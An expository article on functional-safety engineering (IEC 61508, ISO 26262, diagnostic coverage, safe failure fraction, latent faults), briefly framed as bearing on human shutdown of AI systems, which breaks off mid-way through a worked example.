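# Diagnostic coverage and latent faults in functional safety, and what they imply for counting AI shutdown as a safeguard

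## Faults, safety functions and the two standards

Functional safety is the part of the safety of a plant, machine or vehicle that depends on automatic protection working correctly. Examples include airbags, interlocks that stop a press when someone opens the guard, devices that brake a train after it passes a red signal, and emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants. Each combines a way to detect danger with a way to stop it, so engineers have had to ask how useful a stop mechanism is if nobody knows when to use it.

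Their answer is an accounting system based on failure rates, set out in two international standards, IEC 61508 for industry in general and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Under these standards, the credit a designer may claim for a protective mechanism depends heavily on which faults would be detected. People who worry about advanced AI systems often count on a shutdown right, meaning people's ability and authority to stop, retrain or correct a system. That right is a kind of stop mechanism, and it helps only if someone notices when to use it. It is not obvious how far the engineers' accounting applies to a shutdown right, and judging that requires some familiarity with the accounting.

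### A pressure vessel and its shut-off valve

In a simple example, a pump feeds gas into a steel vessel in a chemical plant. The normal pressure is 8 bar, and the walls can safely hold 12 bar. A sensor measures the pressure, and a logic unit (a small computer) compares the reading with a limit of 10 bar. When the reading passes the limit, the logic unit signals a shut-off valve in the feed line to close. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

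Rausand's lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, describe the same three-part structure of detectors, logic solver and actuating items for safety systems in general. Together, the three parts perform a safety function, which here is closing the feed when the pressure exceeds 10 bar. No part can perform it alone, so a perfect valve gives no protection if the sensor is frozen. Engineers use "demand" for an event that requires the function to act, such as the pressure rising above 10 bar. The system must also leave the valve open when there is no demand, because closing it interrupts production.

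The function is meant to bring the vessel to a safe state, a condition in which it poses no unreasonable risk. Closing the feed achieves this because the pump can then no longer raise the pressure. Stopping equipment often makes it safe, but not always, so a designer has to check. Rausand reproduces a note to the IEC definition that covers equipment that must pass through several intermediate safe states, and situations in which a safe state lasts only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. One of Rausand's examples of a safety system is the electronic control of an aircraft's flight surfaces, and switching that off in mid-air would not make the aircraft safe.

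A real vessel would also have an ordinary controller that regulates the pump, an alarm that calls an operator, and a relief valve that vents gas. Rausand treats each as a layer of protection and says that a layer should address a specific hazardous event, be independent of the other layers, be dependable, and be possible to check regularly. Layers can easily lose their independence, for example when the pump controller and the shut-off function share one sensor. A reading stuck at 8 bar can then lead the controller to keep pumping and also prevent the valve from closing.

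### Faults, failures and failure rates

ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail, and a failure as the end of its intended behaviour. Corrosion on the stem of the shut-off valve is a fault. The valve fails when the stem seizes and the valve can no longer close. This failure may not be visible when it happens, because the valve is normally open and stays open.

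The seized valve is a dangerous failure, meaning one that stops a safety function from working when needed or makes it less likely to work. If the valve had instead closed by itself, that would have been a safe failure, because the vessel would have been in its safe state even though the plant would have lost some production. The classification depends on the effect on the safety function, so one component can fail in both ways. For example, a sensor can cause a needless shutdown by reading too high or prevent a necessary one by reading too low.

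Failures also differ in origin. Random hardware failures come from physical processes such as ageing and stress. No one can predict when a particular part will fail in this way, but the average frequency over many parts is fairly stable. People introduce systematic faults through specification, design or software. Suppose an engineer types 15 bar instead of 10 into the logic unit's settings. The valve will then close too late every time, even though all the hardware works correctly. Replacing the logic unit with one that has the same settings does not remove the fault, and if the plant has copied the settings to forty vessels, all forty have it. Rausand defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from its cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. The entry *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon,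 a glossary for the drilling industry, gives the standard example of software bugs, which are present from the start and cause a failure when particular input data activate them.

The two origins call for different remedies. The ILO Encyclopaedia, describing the draft that became IEC 61508, distinguishes fault avoidance, where designers take care not to create faults, from fault tolerance, where they design the system to cope with specified faults. Its example of limited tolerance is a single-channel system whose diagnostics detect certain faults and put it into the safe state before a dangerous failure can occur.

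For random failures engineers use a failure rate, written λ (lambda), which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Good components fail so seldom that the usual unit is the FIT, one failure per billion hours. The rate splits into a safe and a dangerous part:

λ = λ_S + λ_D

For the vessel, suppose that the rates are as follows.

| Part | Safe failures, λ_S (FIT) | Dangerous failures, λ_D (FIT) | Example of a dangerous failure |
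|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 400 | 600 | Reading sticks at 8 bar |
| Logic unit | 800 | 200 | Output stays at "open" |
| Valve | 800 | 1,200 | Stem seizes in the open position |
| Whole function | 2,000 | 2,000 | Feed stays open above 10 bar |

The dangerous rates add up because the function needs all three parts, so a dangerous failure of any one can defeat it. The total of 2,000 FIT is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one dangerous failure in 500,000 hours (about 57 years). This figure describes a population, not how long a single valve or sensor will last. A company with 1,000 such vessels in continuous operation should expect 17 or 18 dangerous failures every year. The arithmetic usually relies on a constant λ, which is reasonable only within the useful life of the parts.

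The failure rate does not include how long each dangerous failure goes unnoticed. For small values, the fraction of time during which the vessel has no working protection is roughly λ_D multiplied by the average time that a dangerous fault remains in place. If the staff learn of every fault and repair it within 24 hours, the fraction is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 24, or about 0.00005. If a fault remains for half a year on average, the fraction is about 0.009. The hardware is the same in both cases, but the protection is about 180 times more likely to be missing in the second. This is the reason to measure diagnostic coverage, the share of the dangerous failure rate that automatic diagnostics detect, and to account separately for latent faults, which can remain unnoticed in the protection itself.

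### Safety integrity levels

Under IEC 61508, a designer states how dependable a safety function must be by assigning it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest. For functions that have to act no more than once a year, the measure is the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand (PFDavg), which is the chance, averaged over time, that the function will not work when it is needed. For the vessel, PFDavg is approximately the fraction of time without protection calculated above.

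| Level | PFDavg, low-demand use | Average number of demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | more than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The level a function needs follows from an assessment of the risk, and the standard does not prescribe it for any particular function. Suppose that the pressure in the vessel passes 10 bar once in ten years, that every such event would burst the vessel if nothing intervened, and that the plant's owner will tolerate a burst from this cause once in 5,000 years. Leaving aside the other layers of protection, the shut-off function may then fail on at most one demand in 500. This requires a PFDavg of 0.002 or lower, and 0.002 lies in the SIL 2 band. The vessel whose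 faults remain for half a year has a PFDavg of about 0.009, which is also in the SIL 2 band but more than four times the owner's limit. Because functions at the same level can differ this much, it is often worth asking for the PFDavg as well.

In IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, the lowest target for a single safety system in low-demand use is 10⁻⁵. A note explains that this is what is currently achievable for relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, and that simpler systems may do better. According to the draft, the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified, but a designer who has met all of the standard's requirements may still claim to have achieved the numerical target. This is a convention, so readers should not take "SIL 3" on a certificate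 for a measured frequency of failures from all causes.

Counting individual demands makes little sense for functions that act often or continuously, such as the control of a car's brakes, so their bands are defined by dangerous failures per hour. The bands range from SIL 4, at 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ (1 to 10 FIT), to SIL 1, at 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ (1,000 to 10,000 FIT).

ISO 26262 has its own scale of four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. Engineers derive the level from three judgements about a hazardous event: how severe the injuries could be, how much of the time the vehicle is in a situation where the event could cause them, and how likely a driver is to be able to prevent the harm. Only the worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, and each step down on any one of them generally lowers the level by one. Events below ASIL A need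 only ordinary quality management. The third judgement, called controllability, already gives some credit to a human who might notice the danger and react. An ASIL does not correspond to a band of PFDavg, and there is no exact conversion between ASILs and SILs. The later arithmetic depends on ISO 26262's numerical hardware targets, which vary with the ASIL and include targets for how completely a design deals with its own faults.

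### IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

IEC 61508 comes from subcommittee 65A of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has seven parts and covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. Committees for particular industries derive their own standards from it. One is IEC 61511 for the process industry, which the owner of a real pressure vessel would normally follow. Another is ISO 26262 for road vehicles, which a subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains. Its first edition, published in 2011, covered passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the second edition, also covers trucks, buses and motorcycles, but not mopeds.

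Both standards are limited in scope. ISO 26262 concerns hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, and ISO's 2026 draft of part 8 expressly excludes a system's nominal performance, meaning how well it does its job when nothing is broken. IEC 61508 requires designers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards and risks, but it has no other binding requirements on the subject and refers designers to separate security standards.

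The second edition of IEC 61508, published in April 2010, is still in force. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the third edition to be available in early 2027. Its committee draft went out for a vote in February 2025, and IEC registered the final text of part 3, on software, on June 1, 2026. Voting on parts 1, 2 and 3 had closed by November 13, 2026, but IEC had not published them as of early December. The revision of ISO 26262 is at an earlier stage. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of part 8 opened on October 14, 2026, and the 2018 edition remains current.

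The new IEC 61508 will mention artificial intelligence only briefly. Part 1 clarifies how AI, as a class of software technology, falls within the scope, and otherwise refers to guidance published elsewhere. The changes to part 2 are more relevant to the vessel and its valve. They include new requirements on common cause failures, in which one cause disables several protections at once, and on diagnostic functions, the automatic checks that detect faults in a safety system while it is running.

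## How detecting faults earns credit for a safety mechanism

Many sensors and logic units test themselves while they run, so staff learn of a fault within seconds or hours instead of months. Under IEC 61508, these tests lower the calculated PFDavg and can also raise the highest SIL that a designer may claim for a given hardware arrangement. The second effect is more controversial, and some reliability researchers reject the measure it depends on.

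### Diagnostic coverage

Engineers divide the dangerous failure rate into a part that automatic diagnostics detect and a part that they miss:

λ_D = λ_DD + λ_DU

The subscripts stand for "dangerous detected" and "dangerous undetected". Diagnostic coverage is the detected share:

DC = λ_DD / λ_D

Rausand also interprets this ratio as the conditional probability that diagnostics will detect a failure when one occurs. Each kind of failure counts in proportion to how often it happens. If a self-test detects nine of ten kinds of dangerous failure, the DC may still be only 20%, because the kind it misses could account for four fifths of λ_D.

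The vessel's pressure sensor has a dangerous failure rate of 600 FIT. Suppose its built-in microprocessor runs self-tests that detect 540 FIT of this and miss 60 FIT. The sensor's DC is then 90%. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009) lists lost signals, drifting or out-of-range signals, and valves in the wrong position as typical findings of such tests. Some tests compare a unit with a fixed reference, such as a voltage or the timing of a signal, and others compare two units with each other. A sensor stuck at 8 bar would pass a range check, since 8 bar is the normal pressure. Comparing it with a second sensor would reveal the fault, but only after the real pressure had moved away from 8 bar.

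The effect on PFDavg is large because a detected fault counts for 24 hours in the calculation, compared with half a year for an undetected one. Without diagnostics, the sensor contributes 600 × 10⁻⁹ × 4,380, or about 0.0026, to the PFDavg of the shut-off function. With a DC of 90%, it contributes about 0.00028, nearly all of it from the 60 FIT that the diagnostics miss.

IEC 61508 caps the DC that a designer may claim for each diagnostic technique at 60% (low), 90% (medium) or 99% (high). ISO 26262 uses the same three figures. These levels of coverage would leave 240, 60 and 6 FIT of the sensor's dangerous failures undetected, so moving from medium to high cuts undetected dangerous failures by nine tenths.

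DC excludes faults that somebody happens to notice and faults that technicians find in proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal what the diagnostics miss. Hauge and colleagues, who describe a method common in the Norwegian petroleum industry, use a broader coverage factor that includes chance observations, such as a control-room operator seeing that a reading has frozen. They recommend judging this separately for each installation, since unmanned and subsea ones have few people to notice faults.

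### Reaching the safe state in time

Detecting a fault prevents an accident only if the system responds in time. IEC 61508 calls the period between a failure that could cause a hazardous event and the event itself the "process safety time", if the safety function does not act. ISO 26262 has a similar quantity, the fault tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. The system must detect the fault and reach the safe state within this period.

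Suppose a fault in an electric steering motor can pull a car out of its lane in 200 milliseconds, and disconnecting the motor takes 30 milliseconds. That leaves 170 milliseconds to detect the fault. If a self-test runs every 50 milliseconds, the system reaches a safe state within 80 milliseconds. If the test runs only once a second, it detects the same faults, but only 17% of them early enough to keep the car in its lane.

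IEC 61508 restricts when a designer may take credit for diagnostics on parts that have no redundancy and belong to a function that acts often or continuously. The interval between tests plus the time to reach the safe state must be shorter than the process safety time. If the function acts often but not continuously, the designer can instead run the tests at least 100 times as often as demands occur.

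Staff have more time to repair the vessel's shut-off function, because a faulty sensor does no harm until the pressure rises. With one demand in ten years, the chance that it comes during a given 24-hour repair is about 1 in 3,650. Even so, Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives credit only for detected failures that force the system into its safe state or that staff resolve quickly compared with the time available for responding to a hazardous event.

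The designer chooses between these two reactions. The logic unit can close the valve as soon as the sensor reports a fault, which is safe but stops production. Or it can raise an alarm and leave the plant running during the repair, but then protection depends on people. Lundteigen reproduces part of a checklist for independent assessors that covers both. Assessors ask whether the program shuts the system down automatically if nobody has repaired the fault within the permitted time. If a fault in a safety-critical input does not trip the system, they ask whether the alarm counts as safety-critical and whether the operators' procedures define what to do.

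Redundancy allows a third reaction to a detected fault. Three sensors may share a function so that any two can trigger a shutdown. When diagnostics find one faulty, the logic unit can ignore it and let either of the remaining two trigger the shutdown alone. *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006) gives this as an example of a compensating measure that maintains protection until the repair.

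The reaction to a detected fault must not depend on the part that has failed. If a position switch shows that the vessel's shut-off valve has seized open, signalling the valve to close has no effect. The designer needs another way to reach the safe state, such as cutting the power to the pump. Without one, detecting the fault is useful only for prompting a repair.

### How coverage limits the SIL

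A designer cannot claim a SIL just because the PFDavg falls in the corresponding band. IEC 61508 also imposes "architectural constraints", which cap the SIL according to how the hardware is arranged and how it fails. Lundteigen compares them to brake pads on people's trust in PFD calculations, because optimistic failure rates can make an overly simple design look adequate. Lundteigen and Rausand also pointed out in 2006 that the calculations include only random hardware failures and usually leave out software, and that analysts may have overlooked some ways the equipment can fail.

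The cap depends on three properties of a subsystem such as the sensors or the valves. The first is its hardware fault tolerance (HFT), the number of dangerous faults it can have and still perform its function. A single valve has an HFT of 0. Two valves one after the other in the feed line have an HFT of 1, because either can stop the gas. In general, if k out of n units must work, the HFT is n − k.

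The second property is the safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_D)

Detected dangerous failures count in the designer's favour here because the standard assumes that an adequate reaction follows.

The third factor is complexity. A type A element is simple, its failure modes and behaviour under fault conditions are well known, and dependable failure data exist for it. An element that doesn't meet all of these conditions is type B. Lundteigen places most valves and switches in type A, and most programmable controllers and smart sensors in type B.

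Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, give the resulting limits as follows.

| SFF | Type A, HFT 0 | Type A, HFT 1 | Type A, HFT 2 | Type B, HFT 0 | Type B, HFT 1 | Type B, HFT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
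| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

The pressure sensor has 400 FIT of safe failures and 600 FIT of dangerous ones, and its microprocessor makes it type B. Without redundancy, its cap depends on its diagnostics:

| DC | λ_DD (FIT) | λ_DU (FIT) | SFF | Highest SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 600 | 40% | Not allowed |
| 60% | 360 | 240 | 76% | SIL 1 |
| 90% | 540 | 60 | 94% | SIL 2 |
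| 99% | 594 | 6 | 99.4% | SIL 3 |

With a DC of 90%, the SFF is (400 + 540) / 1,000 = 94%, and the sensor can be used in a SIL 2 function. A calculated PFDavg in the SIL 3 band would not change this, because the lower of the two results applies.

The weakest subsystem sets the maximum SIL for the whole function. For the vessel this is the valve, which has 800 FIT of safe failures, 1,200 FIT of dangerous failures and no diagnostics. Its SFF is 40%, which limits it to SIL 1 as a single type A element, but the owner needs SIL 2. A second valve in series would raise the HFT to 1, and a diagnostic that detected one third of the valve's dangerous failures would raise the SFF to 60%. Under the table, either change would raise the limit to SIL 2, so detection can substitute for duplicate hardware.

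### Criticism and defence of the safe failure fraction

A designer can raise SFF without making dangerous failures any rarer or easier to detect. Suppose a manufacturer offers a second version of the pressure sensor that gives many more false high readings, so that λ_S rises from 400 to 5,400 FIT while the other failure rates stay the same. The SFF is now (5,400 + 540) / 6,000 = 99%, and the cap rises from SIL 2 to SIL 3. But λ_DU is still 60 FIT, so the new sensor is just as likely as the old one to be frozen when the pressure rises.

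It also causes more needless shutdowns. A company with 1,000 vessels would have about 47 a year from this cause instead of three or four. Hauge and colleagues note that such shutdowns can reduce production and cause emissions from flaring, and that restarting a process is also hazardous. Frequent false alarms may also make operators less likely to believe real ones.

Lundteigen and Rausand described this way of raising SFF in 2006 and thought that the standard's writers had probably not intended it. They went further in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* (2009), concluding that architectural constraints may be necessary to compensate for systematic failures, but that SFF should not determine them and is an unnecessary concept. Lundteigen reported in *Safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (2009) that many manufacturers and users also questioned SFF as a design parameter.

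SFF is also a poor guide to which of two products is safer, because it is a ratio. A very reliable type B sensor might have 40 FIT of safe failures, 40 FIT of detected dangerous failures and 20 FIT of undetected ones. Its SFF would be 80%, which would cap it at SIL 1. The original sensor has three times as many undetected dangerous failures, yet it may be used in a SIL 2 function.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 addressed part of the problem. *Safe vs Dangerous*, an article by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, explains that a failure now counts as safe only if it trips the system or makes a trip more likely. The edition also introduced categories for failures that have no direct effect on the safety function and for failures of components that play no part in it. Neither category counts towards SFF, so a manufacturer can no longer improve its SFF by adding irrelevant circuitry. The sensor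 with 5,400 FIT of false high readings would still qualify for SIL 3 because those failures close the valve.

Classifying failures still requires judgement. In one of Analog Devices' examples, a designer adds a second ground pin to a chip so that losing one pin no longer disables it. On a strict reading, losing either pin counts as a dangerous failure, because it makes the safety function less likely to work, and this failure is very hard to detect. The second pin therefore lowers the chip's SFF despite making the chip safer. Analog Devices also argues that failures of the diagnostics should be classed as having no direct effect. SFF would then exclude them, even though a broken diagnostic lets later faults go unnoticed.

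I think the best argument for SFF is that it resists one common kind of optimism.

 

If a manufacturer understates every failure rate by a factor of ten, the sensor's calculated contribution to PFDavg also falls by a factor of ten, while its SFF stays at 94% and its cap at SIL 2. Hauge and colleagues report that manufacturers often predict failure rates ten or more times lower than operators have seen in service. But they also mention over-optimistic estimates of diagnostic coverage, which SFF does not protect against.

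DC is equally resistant to understated failure rates, and a designer cannot raise it by adding safe failures. This argument therefore supports a cap based on detection more than it supports SFF in particular. In 2006 Lundteigen and Rausand suggested replacing SFF with a "diagnostic failure fraction", λ_DD divided by the total failure rate. Adding safe failures lowers this fraction, from 54% for the original sensor to 9% for the version with more false readings. The limits in the table would need recalibration because the new measure has a different range.

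A more modest defence is that the table preserves good practice. Lundteigen and Rausand ask in their teaching slides whether such prescriptive rules could give false comfort, but conclude that architectural constraints seem useful for preserving good practice. The standard's committee has evidently not abandoned SFF, since IEC's 2025 draft of part 2 retains it, along with separate tables for type A and type B elements.

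Designers who have enough field data can avoid SFF altogether by using Route 2H, the 2010 edition's alternative to the SFF-based Route 1H. Under Route 2H, the minimum HFT depends only on the SIL and the frequency of demands. It is 0 for SIL 1, 1 for SIL 3 and 2 for SIL 4. For SIL 2, it is 0 in low-demand use and 1 in high-demand use. Type B elements still need a DC of at least 60%.

In return, the failure rates must come from experience with similar devices in similar environments, and the calculation must allow for their uncertainty, for example by requiring 90% confidence that the true PFDavg meets the target. There is no agreed minimum amount of experience. Lundteigen cites the certification company Exida's suggestion of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which 1,000 devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate. A later change to the hardware or software can invalidate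 the data. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a SIL 2 function needs two pressure transmitters under Route 1H but only one under Route 2H. But the more cautious failure rates under Route 2H tend to raise the PFDavg, which may force the designer to add redundancy or test more often.

### A general rule for detection and response

A simple formula captures what these requirements have in common. Suppose that dangerous faults occur at a rate λ and that each would cause harm if nothing intervened. Let c be the chance that the protection detects such a fault in time, and let r be the chance that the response then works. The protection handles a fault only if both happen, which has probability c·r. The remaining hazard rate is therefore

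λ(1 − c·r) = λ(1 − c) + λ·c·(1 − r)

On the right-hand side, λ(1 − c) is the rate of faults the protection misses, and λ·c·(1 − r) is the rate of faults it detects but fails to control. The table shows the percentage of the original hazard that remains.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| c = 0.6 | 100% | 46% | 40% |
| c = 0.9 | 100% | 19% | 10% |
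| c = 0.99 | 100% | 11% | 1.1% |

A mechanism that detects 60% of faults and responds successfully to 90% of those leaves 46% of the hazard. Raising the response's success rate to 99.9% reduces this only to 40%, because 40% of the faults never trigger a response. Raising the detection rate to 99% instead reduces it to 11%. Each percentage point added to the smaller probability removes more of the hazard, so an engineer with a limited budget should usually start there, unless it is much more expensive to improve.

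The rule is symmetric, so if c is 0.9 and r is 0.6, better detection brings little benefit. Detection is also worth nothing without a working response, as the column for r = 0 shows.

DC is the share of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, whereas c includes only detection that leaves enough time to respond. The steering test that runs once a second has a DC of 100% for the faults it is designed to find, but its c is only 0.17. SFF favours the designer even more, because it counts every detected dangerous failure as harmless, which in effect sets r to 1.

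The rule also applies to dangers other than faults, such as a rise in the vessel's pressure. Here λ is one demand in ten years, c is the chance that the sensor and logic unit recognise the demand, and r is the chance that the valve closes. Without diagnostics, and with faults that remain for half a year on average, c is about 0.9965 and r is about 0.9947. So 1 − c·r is about 0.009, the PFDavg calculated earlier for the same vessel. A burst would occur about once in 1,100 years, which is more often than the owner's limit of once in 5,000 years.

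The value of r should be the success rate among faults that the protection detects in time, which may differ from the success rate in a convenient test. If the faults that are easiest to detect are also the hardest to control, tests on other faults will make r look too high. The formula also ignores false alarms, so a device that kept the vessel's valve permanently closed would score perfectly on both c and r, even though it would make the vessel unusable.

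### Coverage models and the limits of redundancy

The idea of multiplying reliability by the chance of successful recovery comes from research on fault-tolerant computers, which switch to spare units when something fails. Early calculations tended to assume that the switch always worked. In *Reliability Modeling Techniques for Self-Repairing Computer Systems* (1969), Bouricius, Carter and Schneider dropped this assumption and defined coverage as the probability that a system recovers, given that a fault has occurred. *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, a NASA report by Bavuso (1979), traces the probabilistic concept back to work by Roth and colleagues in 1967.

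This coverage is broader than DC. Bavuso divides it into detecting the fault, isolating it to a particular unit, and recovering by means such as replacing the unit or correcting the software. Failure at any of these steps is a coverage failure, which analysts usually treat as a failure of the whole system. In the notation above, c corresponds to detection, and r to isolation and recovery together. Coverage as the computer literature defines it, written C below, is therefore c·r.

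Coverage matters a great deal in a duplicated system. Suppose a computer has two identical units, either of which can keep it running. Each unit fails on average once in 10,000 hours and takes 10 hours to repair. The computer can fail in two ways. Recovery from the first fault may not succeed, which happens at a rate of 2λ(1 − C), where λ is the failure rate of one unit and C is the coverage. Or recovery may succeed, but the second unit fails before the first is repaired.

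| C | Failed recoveries per million hours | Second failures during repair per million hours | Mean time to system failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | About 570 years |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.2 | About 52 years |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.18 | About 6 years |

Duplication should mean that it takes two faults to stop a system, but there are generally some single faults that can stop it. Arnold (1973) showed in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model* that even a small number of these faults may severely shorten the mean time to failure of a repairable system. If only 1% of faults defeat the recovery, the mean time to failure falls by a factor of about eleven. Faster repair would hardly help, because it reduces only the chance that a second fault occurs before the first is repaired.

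Adding a third unit can raise the total failure rate. With C at 0.99, three units produce about 3 failed recoveries per million hours, since there are more units to fail. The third unit almost eliminates the 0.2 failures during repair, but the total still rises from 2.2 to about 3. Adding hardware helps only while running out of working units is a larger risk than failing to recover from a fault.

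Bavuso found the same pattern in a much larger model of an aircraft computer with ten processors, five data buses and either eight or ten memory modules. The version with ten memory modules was more likely to fail during a ten-hour mission than the version with eight. Bavuso attributed this to extra modules raising the chance of a second fault while the computer is still recovering from the first. The model may have exaggerated the effect, because it treated every such double fault as fatal, although the real machine could survive many of them. Relaxing that assumption would favour more redundancy.

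Dugan and Trivedi later examined recovery in more detail in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1989), developing several models for predicting coverage, including ways to represent events that interfere with recovery. They also compared strategies for handling errors. When a computer detects an error, it can assume the cause is temporary and try to continue with the same unit, or it can remove the unit immediately. Trying to continue saves hardware when the cause is temporary, but they found that it can make the system less reliable overall.

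These models fit systems that have to recognise a faulty unit and switch away from it. Two shut-off valves in series need no switching, because either can stop the gas on its own. If one seizes open and nobody notices, the other still protects the vessel, but the redundancy is gone. The plant may then run for months on one working valve while its safety documents still show a hardware fault tolerance of 1.

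## Hidden faults in the safety mechanism itself

Under ISO 26262, an unnoticed seized valve in a redundant pair is a latent fault. The standard uses a metric to limit the share of a design's failure rate that such faults may make up. The current edition of IEC 61508 contains much less on the subject, but the third edition will add requirements.

### How ISO 26262 classifies faults

The classification starts from a safety goal, a top-level requirement derived from the hazard analysis. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO 26262* (Das and Taylor, 2016) analyses an electric power steering system in which one hazard is steering assistance that the driver did not ask for. A motor-driver chip switches the current through the steering motor, and if it lets through too much, the motor can turn the wheels by itself. A safety mechanism therefore checks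 whether the measured current is plausible and, if it is far too high, opens a relay that disconnects the motor.

To classify a hardware fault, an engineer can work through these questions:

1. Could the fault contribute noticeably to violating the safety goal, either alone or together with another independent fault? If not, it is a safe fault.
2. Could it violate the goal alone if no safety mechanism intervened? If not, it is a multiple-point fault, and the engineer goes to question 4.
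3. Does a safety mechanism cover the element? If none does, the fault is a single-point fault. If one does, the part of the fault that the mechanism fails to control is a residual fault. The rest is a multiple-point fault, because it does harm only if the mechanism has failed too.
4. Does a safety mechanism detect the multiple-point fault in time? If so, it is a detected fault.
5. If no mechanism detects it, does the driver notice it in time? If so, it is a perceived fault. Otherwise it is latent.

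Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* calls the time limit for the last two questions the "multiple-point fault detection interval". Question 1 can take the most work, because a fault may look harmless on its own. According to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, engineers can recognise a multiple-point fault only after identifying the combined failure, for example from a fault tree. ISO 26262 reduces this work by generally letting them ignore faults that matter only in combination with two or more others.

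For the goal of preventing unintended assistance, the classes could look like this:

| Class | Example in the steering system |
|---|---|
| Safe | The relay sticks open, so the motor has no power |
| Single-point | The driver chip passes too much current in a car that has no current check |
| Residual | The chip passes too much current in a way that the check misses |
| Multiple-point, detected | The relay contacts weld shut, and a start-up test finds this |
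| Multiple-point, perceived | A current sensor fails and disables the check, but the steering also becomes jerky and the driver notices |
| Multiple-point, latent | The relay contacts weld shut, and there is neither a test nor a symptom |

A fault's class depends on the safety goal. A relay that sticks open cannot cause unintended assistance, but it causes a sudden loss of assistance, which Das and Taylor treat as a separate hazard.

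One failure rate can also be split between two classes. Das and Taylor estimate that the driver chip passes too much current at a rate of 28 FIT and that the check has a diagnostic coverage of 90%. Residual faults therefore account for 2.8 FIT, and detected multiple-point faults for the other 25.2 FIT.

Residual faults are different from latent faults, though people often confuse them. A residual fault is in the part that the mechanism monitors, here the driver chip, and can cause an accident without any other fault. A typical latent fault is in the mechanism itself, here the relay, and has no effect until the driver chip also fails. The designer can reduce residual faults by improving the current check, but only a test of the relay would reveal that it has welded.

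Residual risk is a broader term for the risk that remains after all protective measures, and both residual and latent faults contribute to it. In part 5 of the standard, ISO (2018) requires evidence that the residual risk from random hardware failures is "sufficiently low", explained in a note as comparable to the risk from products already in use and known to be safe. A design with no latent faults would still have residual risk, for example from software errors.

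### The two metrics and the failure-rate target

Engineers calculate two ratios for each safety goal. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the failure rate that cannot violate the goal without a second fault:

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

Here λ_SPF is the rate of single-point faults, λ_RF is the rate of residual faults, and the sums cover all the safety-related hardware. The web page *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* points out that this ratio closely resembles the safe failure fraction (SFF) of IEC 61508, except that it also treats multiple-point faults as safe. This is probably why the standard adds a latent fault metric (LFM), which leaves out the single-point and residual faults and gives the share of the remaining failure rate that is not latent:

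LFM = 1 − Σλ_MPF,latent / Σ(λ − λ_SPF − λ_RF)

A third figure, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), is an absolute rate. It is the average probability per hour, over the vehicle's operating life, that random hardware failures violate the safety goal.

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| LFM | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
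| PMHF | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

The figures for ASIL B and the LFM figure for ASIL C are recommendations. ASIL A has no targets. Designers may also derive their targets from a similar, well-trusted design. Instead of calculating the PMHF, they may assess each possible cause of a violation individually. If a design misses an SPFM or LFM target, an assessor judges the designer's explanation of how the design still achieves the safety goal.

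Das and Taylor give 9,500 operating hours as a typical useful life for a car. At the PMHF target of 10 FIT, a fleet of a million cars would violate the safety goal about 95 times over that life.

These figures are from the 2018 edition. ISO (2026) is revising parts 5 and 8, and the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA expected the new edition in late 2027 (*Evolution of Functional Safety*, 2024).

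### A worked example

Suppose a part has a failure rate of 100 FIT, and any of its failures would violate an ASIL D safety goal if nothing intervened. A safety mechanism detects and controls 99% of these failures. The mechanism has a failure rate of 20 FIT. Its failures do no harm by themselves, but each one disables it without any visible sign.

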